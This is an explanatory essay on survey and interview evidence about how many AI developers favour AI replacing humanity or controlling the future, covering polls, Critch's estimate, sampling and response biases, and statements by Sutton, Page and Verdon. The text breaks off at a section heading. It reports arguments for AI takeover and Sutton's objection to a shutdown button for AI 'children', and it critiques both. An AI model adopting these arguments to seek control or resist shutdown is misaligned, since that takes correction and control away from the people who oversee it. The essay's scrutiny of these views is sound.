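# What AI developers think about AI replacing humanity or controlling the future: the survey evidence

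## What AI successionism is, and what a survey of it has to separate

AI successionism is the view that AI systems should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the beings that control the future, even if humans die out. Controlling the future here means having the final say over what happens to civilisation in the long run. Some people who research and build AI hold this view, and a few defend it in public. How many of their colleagues agree matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the profession with the technology, but it is hard to measure. The obvious words for a questionnaire, such as "replace", "take over" and "control", each cover several opinions, and a person can hold one of these opinions while finding another appalling.

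The idea of AI successionism is older than its name. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children", a phrase that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay on why such ideas spread. Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page, who wanted digital minds to take over, accused Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, of "speciesism" (an unfair preference for one's own species) for not wanting the same. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, gave a talk titled "AI Succession" in July 2023. The market researcher Dan Faggella organises events around the "Worthy Successor", Faggella's term for an AI so valuable in itself that humans should willingly give way to it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher and a critic of the idea, introduced the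 word "successionism" in 2024 for the attitude of people who foresee that machines will drive humans extinct within our lifetimes and accept it. By 2026 journalists were using the word more loosely. Samuel applies it to people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and would accept human extinction as a consequence, whether or not they predict it.

### Views that resemble it

Transhumanists think that humans should use technology to change themselves, so that whoever inherits the world is an altered human and not a separate machine. In conversation, people sometimes mix this view with successionism. At a Worthy Successor symposium in New York in September 2025, Samuel met a biologist who wanted AI to work out how best to merge humans with machines, which is a transhumanist goal. The biologist then wanted people to let AI direct its own evolution and, with it, theirs, which is close to succession.

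Mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into software, belongs with transhumanism if one believes that the copy is still the person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to believe something like this. In a 2017 blog post, he described two possible futures. Humans could serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the program that starts a computer's main system) and then fade out, or they could find a way to merge with it. Altman wanted the merger, and in 2016 he had told an interviewer how much uploading appealed to him. So a person can look forward to leaving biology behind and still reject replacement by AI. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, which discusses the post, counters that uploaded people would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species. Survey respondents will also disagree about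 this, so a question about "humanity surviving" will mean different things to them.

Others expect humans and AIs to live side by side. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes speakers who hold that AI and biological life can coexist, or that future generations may consist of people, machines and hybrids. Humans would survive in such a future but might not be in control, since billions of them could live contentedly under AI rule.

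Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defends a version of that outcome in *Against Against Handover*, from autumn 2026. Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which humans put their own interests first but conclude that aligned AIs (AIs that reliably pursue what is good for people) would serve those interests well if put in control. Alexander starts by arguing that would-be dictators fail today because they need workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. Once machines do both jobs, that safeguard is gone unless the machine soldiers are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any leader, and making them so already hands over the foundation of the state. Alexander then extends the argument to an AI president and finally to a godlike AI that arranges the world as it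 sees fit. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that people in such a world would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Handoverism is still not successionism, because it is justified only by human welfare and would fail by its own standard if humans died out. But a survey question that mentions only control will count handoverists as successionists.

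Humanity could also lose control without anyone favouring it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. They summarise earlier work by Kulveit and co-authors on gradual disempowerment, in which the incentives acting on economies, cultures and states slowly pull all three away from what people want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar path, in which humans gradually cede control as AI systems take over their economic, political and social functions. However, that paper reserves the term "replacement doctrine" for the much milder prediction that AI will do many of the tasks people now do. A developer who tells a pollster that AI will "replace humans" may therefore mean only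 that it will do work such as accountancy.

### Torres's objection to the term

Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, thinks the word "successionism" will lead readers of recent journalism to suppose that AI successionists are the only people in the industry whose plans end with biological humans gone (*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Torres points to a larger group who want "posthumans" to take charge of the world but insist that these be transformed versions of people, and who often object strongly to machines built from scratch in that role. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and treats their dispute as a disagreement within one camp.

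The argument for grouping them together has two steps: humans create or become a posthuman species, and that species then replaces everyone else. Torres grants that someone can accept the first step and reject the second, but thinks the second would soon follow in practice, because biological humans would be useless to far more capable beings and would use up resources those beings could put to other ends. On this reasoning, Torres counts Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the pro-extinctionists who are not AI successionists. Amodei has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though Torres adds that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

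Torres is right about the scope of the term. Even if a poll found that few developers are successionists, many could still be content with a world without biological humans. To find out, the poll would have to ask separately about transformed humans.

The two-step argument is weaker because it confuses what people want with what would happen if they got it. The second step is a forecast, and it assumes that posthumans would value their ancestors only for their usefulness, which a defender of coexistence could reasonably dispute. Even if the forecast is correct, someone who wants longer lives and digital minds and does not foresee extinction may be careless, but does not want extinction. A survey that scored such a person as wanting it would be recording Torres's prediction instead of the respondent's opinion. Also, a transhumanist alive today can hope to be one of the successors, whereas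 no human can under AI succession. The narrow term preserves this difference, which matters a great deal to the people concerned.

### Four attitudes that one person can hold separately

The same confusion of forecast with preference recurs throughout this debate. *Why They Disagree* classifies the dispute over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor as a disagreement about both forecasts and evaluations. A survey needs a finer division than that, with separate questions for at least four attitudes.

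| Attitude | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Expecting | How likely is it that AI systems will control the future? |
| Accepting | If that happened, would you regard it as a tolerable outcome? |
| Wanting | Would you prefer it to a future that humans control? |
| Helping | Would you work to bring it about? |

Critch defines successionists as people who foresee the end of humanity and accept it, which covers the first two rows. Samuel's definition falls in the last two rows, because it requires believing that people should usher in the successor. Two pollsters could each measure a published definition accurately and still count different people.

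Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, fits the first row alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano said people would quite likely lose the ability to control AI systems during a rapid run-up to superintelligence. He put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano does not favor succession, and he concluded from this forecast that developers should pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

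Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI lab who is harder to classify. He expects a benevolent AI to rule a permanently disempowered humanity. He says this is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying, and he keeps building AI because he thinks nobody can stop the process now. Whether he is helping to bring about succession depends on whether "helping" means working towards it on purpose or doing work that one expects to lead to it, so a survey question has to specify which. Under the second definition, almost every AI developer who expects AI to take control is helping, including those who dread it.

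His case also shows that a question about whether AI succession is "acceptable" needs to specify the alternative, because he is comparing AI rule with extinction, not with humans staying in charge. The question also needs to specify when succession would happen and what the successor would be like. Someone could consistently welcome a successor after ten thousand years of careful thought but fight to prevent one in the next ten years. Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that whatever form arrives by default is good.

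People who expect AI to replace humanity may come to accept it over time. Kulveit suggests that people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it is dangerous feel an uncomfortable tension, which they can relieve by believing that replacement would be good, or even heroic. Kulveit offers no data for this, but predicts that the tension is strongest among those closest to the most advanced work. A survey could test that prediction if it reported their answers separately from those of other developers.

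### Which developers, and which of them answer

An AI developer, in the broad sense, is anyone who researches or builds AI. No survey reaches all of them, so each survey picks a group its organisers can reach. Conference authors, who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, are the easiest to find because their papers list their names and often their email addresses. Many are academics or students, and many work on problems far removed from the most advanced systems. Company employees build those systems, but outsiders have no full list of these employees, and an employer may discourage them from answering. Company leaders are few, and their statements also reach investors, regulators and voters.

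Opinions in these groups can differ even within one firm. In November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the news site Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will and should hand authority over to AI systems. The company disputed this portrayal, and Amodei, its chief executive, replied that turning governance over to AI was a bad idea, in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Both accounts may be true, in which case Amodei's opinion is a poor guide to that of his staff. But Axios relied on unnamed sources and didn't indicate how many employees hold this view. Its phrase "will and should" also combines the first and third rows of the table. In the same statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei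 made the related complaint that people confuse AI governing the world with AI doing larger tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

Leaders' statements can be too brief to classify. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as a call for replacement. Teslo, more cautiously, thought Musk had made peace with the possibility. One sentence on social media is not enough to tell whether he wants replacement or only accepts that it may happen.

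Once surveyors have chosen a group, the result depends on who replies. A low response rate (the share of invited people who answer) does little harm if people who don't answer hold similar views to those who do. If their views differ, the result has non-response bias, which can be large compared with the share who hold a rare opinion. Suppose surveyors invite 1,000 developers, 150 answer, and 15 favour succession, which is 10% of those who answered. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the other 850 agree, to 86.5%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but people with strong feelings about AI taking over, for or against, have the most reason to respond.

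A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. For example, coverage of Anthropic has described one alleged view both as the belief that humanity should "cede some decision-making authority" to AI and as the belief that it should "surrender human free will". Survey respondents would be unlikely to agree with both wordings at the same rate.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers one expects others to approve of. The people at the New York symposium know their view is taboo, and Samuel could attend only by agreeing to quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers. Developers who are that careful may well keep quiet about their view in an interview, or in a survey they do not trust to be anonymous. In some groups, the pressure is to endorse the view instead. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium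 that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

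## Polls and estimates of how many developers want AI to control the future

No one appears to have surveyed a defined sample of AI developers (one drawn from a stated group by a stated method) and asked them directly whether AI systems should replace humanity or control the future. A few polls come close, but each used either a different question or the wrong respondents. Andrew Critch, the safety researcher who introduced the word "successionism", guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be content to see humanity go extinct for the sake of some other goal. Neither the polls nor his guess justifies quoting a percentage as a finding. A proper poll would help, but less than one might hope, because small percentages are easy to get badly wrong.

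### Polls that come close

The most relevant question, "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?", comes from the *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which the physicist Max Tegmark put online to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. Superintelligence here means general intelligence far beyond human level. Tegmark sensibly asked separately whether people wanted superintelligence at all, since someone who hopes nobody ever builds it can still have a view on who should be in charge if it comes. But the survey was open to anyone, and its first 14,866 respondents were self-selected. Some may have been AI developers, but even a large majority for one answer would mostly reflect the views of people curious about a popular book. The word "control" is also ambiguous. A handoverist, who wants aligned AIs in charge for the sake of human welfare, and a successionist, who would accept human extinction,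 could both answer that the machines should have it.

Hugo de Garis, who directed a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, gave talks about "artilects" (artificial intellects), imagined machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human being. He recounts in *The Artilect War* (2008) that he usually ended by asking the audience to vote yes or no on whether "humanity should build artilects" despite the risk that they might one day decide "to wipe out humanity". The audience usually split about evenly, with 40% to 60% voting yes.

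The vote doesn't show that half of technically minded people would welcome human extinction. De Garis gives no head counts and does not describe the audiences, so readers can't tell how many developers voted. The question also measures tolerance of a risk. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand and expects enormous benefits can vote yes while finding extinction abhorrent. People who want to become artilects themselves, whom de Garis calls "Cyborgs", had no option of their own and had to side with one camp or the other. De Garis also noticed that most people were highly ambivalent, which a yes-or-no vote conceals.

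The online publication Cybernews surveyed AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning answered online between 1 and 9 October. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half would slow or stop it. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

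No question about who should control the future appears in either report, and the other answers are not a reliable measure of views on it. A successionist who expects machines to replace people might well describe AI's effect on humanity as extremely negative and still welcome it. A successionist could also want to slow AI development, since anyone who hopes for a worthy successor has a reason to want it built carefully.

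The AI researcher Leo Gao has polled people in person at AI conferences. Gao's *My hobby*, a post from March 2026, traces the habit to a walk with friends near San Francisco, when they argued about how out of touch their circle had become. Gao claimed that half of the people at NeurIPS, the largest conference for AI researchers, would not know what AGI meant. (It stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) To test this, Gao stopped people in the hall at the 2024 conference and asked them what the letters stood for. Of 38 people, 24 (63%) knew. Some of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

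Gao repeated the exercise with 115 people at NeurIPS 2025. At ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, Gao asked 21 people for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. The median answer was 10%, and a few high answers raised the mean to 18.7%.

None of the conference rounds that Gao describes included a question about succession or human control. A p(doom) figure measures what someone expects, and a person who answers 50% could dread the outcome or look forward to it. Most of the people Gao approached agreed to answer, so it would not be hard to ask researchers about succession in person. But more than a third of the first group could not say what the best-known acronym in their field stands for. Fewer would fail to do so today, but a surveyor would still need to explain the term "successors" to the same crowd, and many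 would form their opinions on the spot.

### Critch's guess

Critch published his estimate in 2024, in an essay on how humanity might die out after machines take over the economy. He based the estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in the field. He wrote that many of them had told him humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

The lower end of the range is better supported than the upper end. If Critch had talked to 300 developers, 1% would be three people, and "many" surely means more than three. But this applies only to the developers Critch talks to. He has worked on controlling AI since 2012, and people who discuss the end of humanity with a safety researcher in Berkeley have probably thought about it more than the average conference author has. Gao's friends were arguing about this kind of bubble. The figure may also be too high because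 a colleague who calmly says that humanity should be replaced is hard to forget, and because some people say such things for effect.

The estimate also covers a different group than a poll about control would. Critch counts people who would tolerate extinction out of selfishness, short-sightedness or dislike of humanity, as well as those who see AI systems as humanity's children. An executive who would risk everyone's life to get rich may have no opinion on whether AI should control the future, so the share who want AI in control could be lower than Critch's range. It could also be higher, because Critch doesn't count people who want a benevolent AI to govern humans rather than replace them.

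In the same essay, Critch expects 1–10% of all humans to go along willingly as machines gradually push people out of the economy. This forecast of public behavior is easy to confuse with the similar figure for developers, which describes attitudes Critch had already met.

Critch presents his range as personal experience. It is a reasonable starting point because he has paid attention to the matter for years, and nobody else with inside knowledge seems to have given a number with a comparable explanation.

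### What a result of 10% would mean

Suppose that surveyors did ask 100 randomly chosen developers whether AI should control the future, and 10 said yes. Luck could have put too many or too few successionists among the 100. If the true share is $p$, the share in a random sample of $n$ people typically misses it by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which statisticians call the standard error. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. One can therefore go through the possible values of $p$ and discard each one for which a result of 10% would have been a surprise.

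The poll's result of 10% gives a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 17.4% for the true share of developers who want AI in control. This is the Wilson interval, which includes every true share for which 10% is within 1.96 standard errors. If the true share were 5.5%, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 4.5 points, the distance from 5.5% up to 10%. If it were 17.4%, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 7.4 points, the distance from 17.4% down to 10%. The interval extends further above 10% than below it because samples vary more as the true share gets closer to a half.

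Gao's first sample had only 38 people. If they are treated as a random sample, 24 correct answers give a wide interval of about 47% to 77%, which is consistent with Gao's original claim that half wouldn't know the term. If Gao had asked 38 people about succession and none had favoured it, the true share could still have been 9%, close to the top of Critch's range.

More respondents would fix this part of the problem. With 100 yes answers out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%. Even 300 randomly chosen developers would distinguish the two ends of Critch's range, since 3 yes answers would give an interval of 0.3% to 2.9% and 30 would give 7.1% to 13.9%. These calculations assume that everyone the surveyors pick replies, reads the question and answers truthfully.

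### When most people don't reply

In the earlier example of 1,000 invited developers, 150 answered, 15 of them said yes, and the true share could lie anywhere from 1.5% to 86.5%. Those limits come from a weighted average of the people who answered and the people who didn't:

$$\text{true share} = 0.15 \times 10\% + 0.85 \times q$$

Here $q$ is the share of successionists among the 850 developers who didn't reply. The survey doesn't measure $q$, so it could be anything from zero to 100%. Inviting more people wouldn't narrow the range, which would be the same with 10,000 invitations, 1,500 replies and 150 yes answers. Only a higher response rate would narrow it, and even if 60% of the developers replied, the range would run from 6% to 46%. A response rate of 15% is realistic, since the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a large survey of conference authors, had a rate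 of 17%.

Smaller differences in willingness to respond still distort a poll's result. The table shows the true share of successionists when 10% of respondents say yes, depending on how willing successionists are to take part compared with everyone else.

| Successionists' willingness to reply | True share |
|---|---|
| Three times that of other developers | 3.6% |
| Twice | 5.3% |
| The same | 10% |
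| Half | 18.2% |
| A third | 25% |

These figures come from the ratio of successionists to other developers. Among those who replied, that ratio is one to nine. If successionists were twice as willing to reply as other developers, the true ratio would be one to eighteen, making successionists 5.3% of the whole. A difference of this size is quite possible for a question about the end of humanity. Successionists might be more willing to reply because they welcome the question, or less willing because they suspect the email is from a journalist. Surveyors can reduce the problem by leaving the subject out of the invitation, so that people decide whether to take part before they know what the survey will ask about.

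Stopping people in a corridor, as Gao did, avoids some of this because most of them answer. But Gao asked a harmless question about what an acronym stands for, and people who answer that may refuse to tell a stranger whether they think humanity should survive.

### When some people don't mean their answer

Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions much more than estimates of common ones. Suppose that 2% of developers favour succession, and that 8% of respondents pick yes or no at random, perhaps to finish quickly. Half of the random answers are yes, which adds 4 percentage points. The other 92% of respondents answer sincerely, which adds 0.92 × 2%, or 1.84 points. The poll would therefore show 5.8% in favour, almost three times the true figure. If no developers favoured succession, it would still show 4%. For an opinion that 40% of developers hold, the same carelessness would produce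 a result of 40.8%, an error of only 0.8 points.

The 8% is an assumption, but the real rate is unlikely to be zero. In one of the polls of the American public that Gao ran through a commercial service, 5% of respondents said that Sam Altman was known as a musician, an actor or a member of Congress. Some of them surely made an honest mistake, and developers may read questions more carefully than people who answer polls for gift cards. But Gao warns that respondents may be trolling, and trolls distort results more than careless people do because their answers all skew in the same direction. If 2% of respondents choose the most shocking answer for fun, a true share of 2% appears as 4%.

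Surveyors can measure some of this noise by asking the same yes-or-no question twice, some distance apart. A person answering at random will give two different answers half the time, so if 4% of respondents contradict themselves, about 8% are probably answering at random. The surveyors could then correct a reported 10% to 6.5%. Offering more than two options also helps. If only one of five options favours succession, the 8% answering at random would add 1.6 points to it instead of 4, and a true 2% would appear as 3.4%. Neither method filters out trolls, because they read the question and answer it consistently.

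### What taboo and anonymity do to the figure

Developers who answer carefully may still lie. For an employee of a company that promises the public safe AI, admitting to wanting human extinction could end a career. If half of the successionists in a sample deny their view, a true share of 10% appears as 5%. Where the view is fashionable, as at the New York symposium, people may instead claim more enthusiasm than they feel. Polling in person adds to the pressure. Even when the question was only what AGI stands for, Gao noticed that people answered more or less enthusiastically depending on who was standing nearby.

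Anonymous polling is the obvious way to ask about a taboo view. It would probably raise the share of developers who say yes, both because people who hold the view could admit it safely and because others would feel freer to joke. If 3% said yes under their own names and 9% said yes anonymously, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from successionists who had been hiding their view and how much came from people joking. A box in which respondents explain their answer would help, since someone who has thought about the matter will usually have something to say. Gao used boxes like this when asking Americans about living forever.

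Randomised response hides each person's true answer even from the surveyors. Each respondent privately rolls a die, then says yes on a one, says no on a six, and answers truthfully on any other roll. A yes doesn't reveal the respondent's view, because they may have rolled a one. The surveyors can still estimate the true share, because they know that one in six people had to say yes and two-thirds answered truthfully. If 20% say yes, 16.7 percentage points came from people who rolled a one and the remaining 3.3 came from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the estimated true share is 5%.

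The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 300 respondents and a true share of 5%, a direct question has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Using the die raises it to about 6.8 points, which is more than the share being measured. Reducing the margin to about 2 points would take about 3,000 respondents. The 2023 ESPAI survey, the largest of its kind at the time, had 2,778.

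## Interviews and public statements: the reasons developers give

Long interviews and public statements can show why someone who builds AI would be content to see it replace humanity, which even an accurate poll would not explain. The few people who defend the idea in public make a more careful case than headlines suggest, and parts of it are plausible. But their argument fails where they infer who should control the future from how valuable AI lives could be, and they give no good reason for humans to die out.

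### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

The earliest large collection of such conversations is a set of 97 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which accompanied the first eleven transcripts, reports that Gates emailed these researchers cold, paid them, and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. About two-thirds of the 97 worked only in academia and 38 were PhD students, so the interviews provide little evidence about the views of the people who build the most advanced systems.

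The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Gates cited GPT-3, an earlier text generator, as an example of recent progress. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AI able to do all current human jobs would eventually exist, but only about a quarter of all interviewees named a date within 50 years. One interviewee, an anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, expected life in 50 years to be "the same news with a different veneer". Many interviewees saw replacement by AI as a question about the remote future, if they considered it a question at all.

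Gates asked interviewees what excited and worried them about AI, what the world would look like in at least 50 years, and whether very general systems, such as an AI chief executive, would ever exist. Gates then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Each argument ended with the words "and this is dangerous", and interviewees were split on both.

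So the interviewer didn't ask anyone whether it would be good for AI to take over. A successionist would have had to raise the idea unprompted, just after the interviewer had presented loss of control as a danger. The project's main findings include counts of people who worried more about misuse of AI than about AI with the wrong goals (17) and people who might work on alignment (13), but not of people who would welcome replacement. The coding was also rough, because one person labelled most of the recurring answers and Gates corrected some of the labels without checking them all. Someone could count the successionists in the 83 transcripts that interviewees agreed to release, but the count would miss anyone who held the view and didn't volunteer it.

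Some of the answers are hard to interpret. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates asked Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, how likely a great future was. Duvenaud replied that whatever takes over will be "having a great time", but that people today will struggle to preserve their values. He thought the successors would probably live on computers and that we wouldn't consider them very human, even if they began as simulations of people. He called himself a transhumanist and said he would love to be part of a planet-sized computer brain someday. But he also said we will probably be horrified by the future, "and that's the best we can hope for", because anyone can find something appalling in any possible future.

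A reader could classify Duvenaud as either a successionist or an opponent, because he expresses both praise for the successors and dread. He clearly expects succession, but he seems resigned to it rather than in favor of it. He later gave feedback on Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous.

The neuroscientist's view is easier to classify, as support for creating new minds but not for putting them in charge. This interviewee liked the idea of creating general AI, perhaps something "not all that different from an ordinary person", but did not want to see an AI chief executive.

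### What people said at the symposium

Sigal Samuel reported in Vox in May 2026 on what some developers say to a more sympathetic audience. The setting was the Worthy Successor symposium, an invitation-only event held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI.

Dan Faggella, the organiser, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might carry it much further than people can, with kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. If so, he suggested, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

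Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company, whom Samuel had agreed not to name, told her that it would be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human writing, so the human spirit will live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it."

His reason is much weaker than Faggella's, which depends on the successors being conscious. The researcher's would hold even if the machines felt nothing, since they would still have learned from human writing. A library that outlasted its readers would also preserve human writing, but few people would take much comfort in that. The remark is still the clearest report of an AI company employee accepting human extinction, though it is unclear from it whether he would prefer that outcome or is working towards it.

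An invited gathering can show that a view has reached people inside major AI companies and what reasons its supporters give, but not how common the view is. The organisers wanted people interested in the subject, and some guests, such as Brad Carson and the transhumanists, did not want machines to replace humanity. Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and points to the guests' employers. But those companies have thousands of employees, and a few could have attended whether the view was rare or common among their colleagues.

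Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has a different impression of how common the view is. He told the writer David A. Price that such talk is common at AI researchers' dinners and parties, where some people say that having children makes a person unduly loyal to the human species. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reproduces long passages of Price's October 2025 essay for The Wall Street Journal, quotes Lanier as saying that the believers are few but hold positions "of great influence".

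In a 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun similarly said that so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may determine what happens to everyone. Sun also said that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. That gives people there a reason to sound less worried about the end of humanity than they are.

### Statements by Sutton, Page and Verdon

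Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025, has been the most open. He told Price that AIs are more like children than like other inventions, and asked whether parents would want a button that switches off a child who does the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

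That answer is conditional, since Sutton said he would accept extinction if a further claim about the universe were true. He did not say that the claim is true or that he hopes for extinction. Press coverage tends to omit the condition. Landymore's summary of Price's essay is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which is wrong in Sutton's case because he spoke on the record and expressed no such hope.

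Larry Page's views are known mainly from other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds rather than let the best minds win. If Tegmark remembers the conversation accurately, Page not only expected digital minds to succeed humanity but wanted them to. But the book came out two years after the 2015 argument in which Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, and Tegmark has long warned about the dangers of AI.

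The physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, and writes about it as "Beff Jezos". In a statement of its principles that Kulveit quotes at length, Verdon starts from a physics theory about how matter organises itself to take in energy, and concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). E/acc aims to help this process along. Vox also quotes Verdon's line that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, this means e/acc is indifferent to whether the future is biological. It doesn't call for getting rid of humans, but it gives no reason to save them if they got in the way.

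### The argument, premise by premise

These people don't all reason alike, but Faggella, Page and Sutton can be read as defending versions of one argument:

1. Value does not depend on biology. A mind made of silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.
2. AIs could have far more of what is valuable than humans ever could.
3. Whoever can realise more value should inherit control of the future.
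4. So if such AIs come to exist, they should inherit control, even if humans die out.

Someone could accept any one of the three premises and reject the others. Many people who want to protect AI systems from mistreatment, for example, accept that silicon minds could matter but would be appalled by the conclusion.

#### Does value depend on biology?

The usual objection is that AIs may not be conscious. If they have no experiences, a universe full of them would contain no joy and would be a disaster by Faggella's own standard. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that consciousness requires a living body, in which case no computer could be conscious.

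Successionists can answer with a thought experiment in which chips replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time, each doing exactly the same job as the neuron it replaces, until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps reporting vivid experiences. It is hard to say when those experiences would have faded, and strange to think that they faded while the person still sincerely described them. So silicon can probably support consciousness.

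I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, but it only covers chips that copy a brain.

Today's AI systems are not copies of brains, so someone can accept that silicon minds are possible and still doubt that the AIs companies build have any experiences.

A successionist can concede much of this doubt and argue that the stakes outweigh it. If a future under human control is worth 1, one under conscious AIs is worth 1,000, and one under AIs that feel nothing is worth 0, then handing over has an expected value of 500 when there is a 50% chance that the successors are conscious. Even with a 1% chance, the expected value is 10, which is still more than the 1 for human control.

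Nobody knows how to measure the 1,000, and the whole result depends on it. But even with that number, waiting has the higher expected value. If a century of research raised the chance of a conscious successor from 50% to 60%, the expected value would rise from 500 to 600, and the delay would use up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The best objection is that humanity might ruin its prospects while it waits. Duvenaud told Gates that he feared a permanent dystopia like North Korea, with or without AI. But for that danger to cancel the gain from waiting, successionists who want to hand over soon would need to defend two claims, that the chance of a permanent disaster during the century exceeds one in six and that handing over early would prevent it.

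#### Could AIs have more of what is valuable?

Samuel objects in Vox that value is always value to someone, that no cosmic observer assigns it, and that humans are valuable to humans. If so, the claim that AIs would be "more valuable" leaves out whom they would be more valuable to.

A successionist can reply that a conscious AI is someone too, and that its life would be valuable to it. That seems right, so Samuel's point doesn't show that AI lives would be worthless. It does make it harder to rank human and AI lives on one scale. People do make some comparisons of this kind, as when a doctor treats the patient in worse pain first, but the doctor is comparing two patients' needs in order to help both. Being able to do that doesn't imply being able to rank two kinds of being to decide which should exist.

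Any scale also has to measure the right thing. Verdon's principles show how a scale can fail to do this, since a star turns a huge amount of free energy into entropy with no one inside it to benefit. Faggella's scale, conscious experience, is far more plausible, but Kulveit argues that much of what people value may be too subtle to state explicitly, and that our understanding of consciousness and meaning is incomplete. Replacing humanity could permanently destroy something good before anyone had worked out what it was.

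The successionist's strongest argument here is that a preference for humans based only on species membership is speciesism, which is hard to distinguish from racism. One answer is that people can be loyal to their own group without holding others in contempt. Parents who put their own children first don't think other children are worthless, and they would be wrong to harm those children for a small benefit to their own. Similarly, people could owe conscious AIs decent treatment without being obliged to hand the planet over to them.

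Sutton and Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children", would reply that AIs are our children. The economist Robin Hanson similarly describes AIs as humanity's descendants in Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*. The comparison has some force because most parents accept that their children will live by different values, but parents don't usually accept that one child may kill the others. Societies also restrain grown children who threaten people, sometimes in prison. So even if AIs are our children, it doesn't follow that we should give up the means to stop them.

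#### Should whoever can realise more value inherit control?

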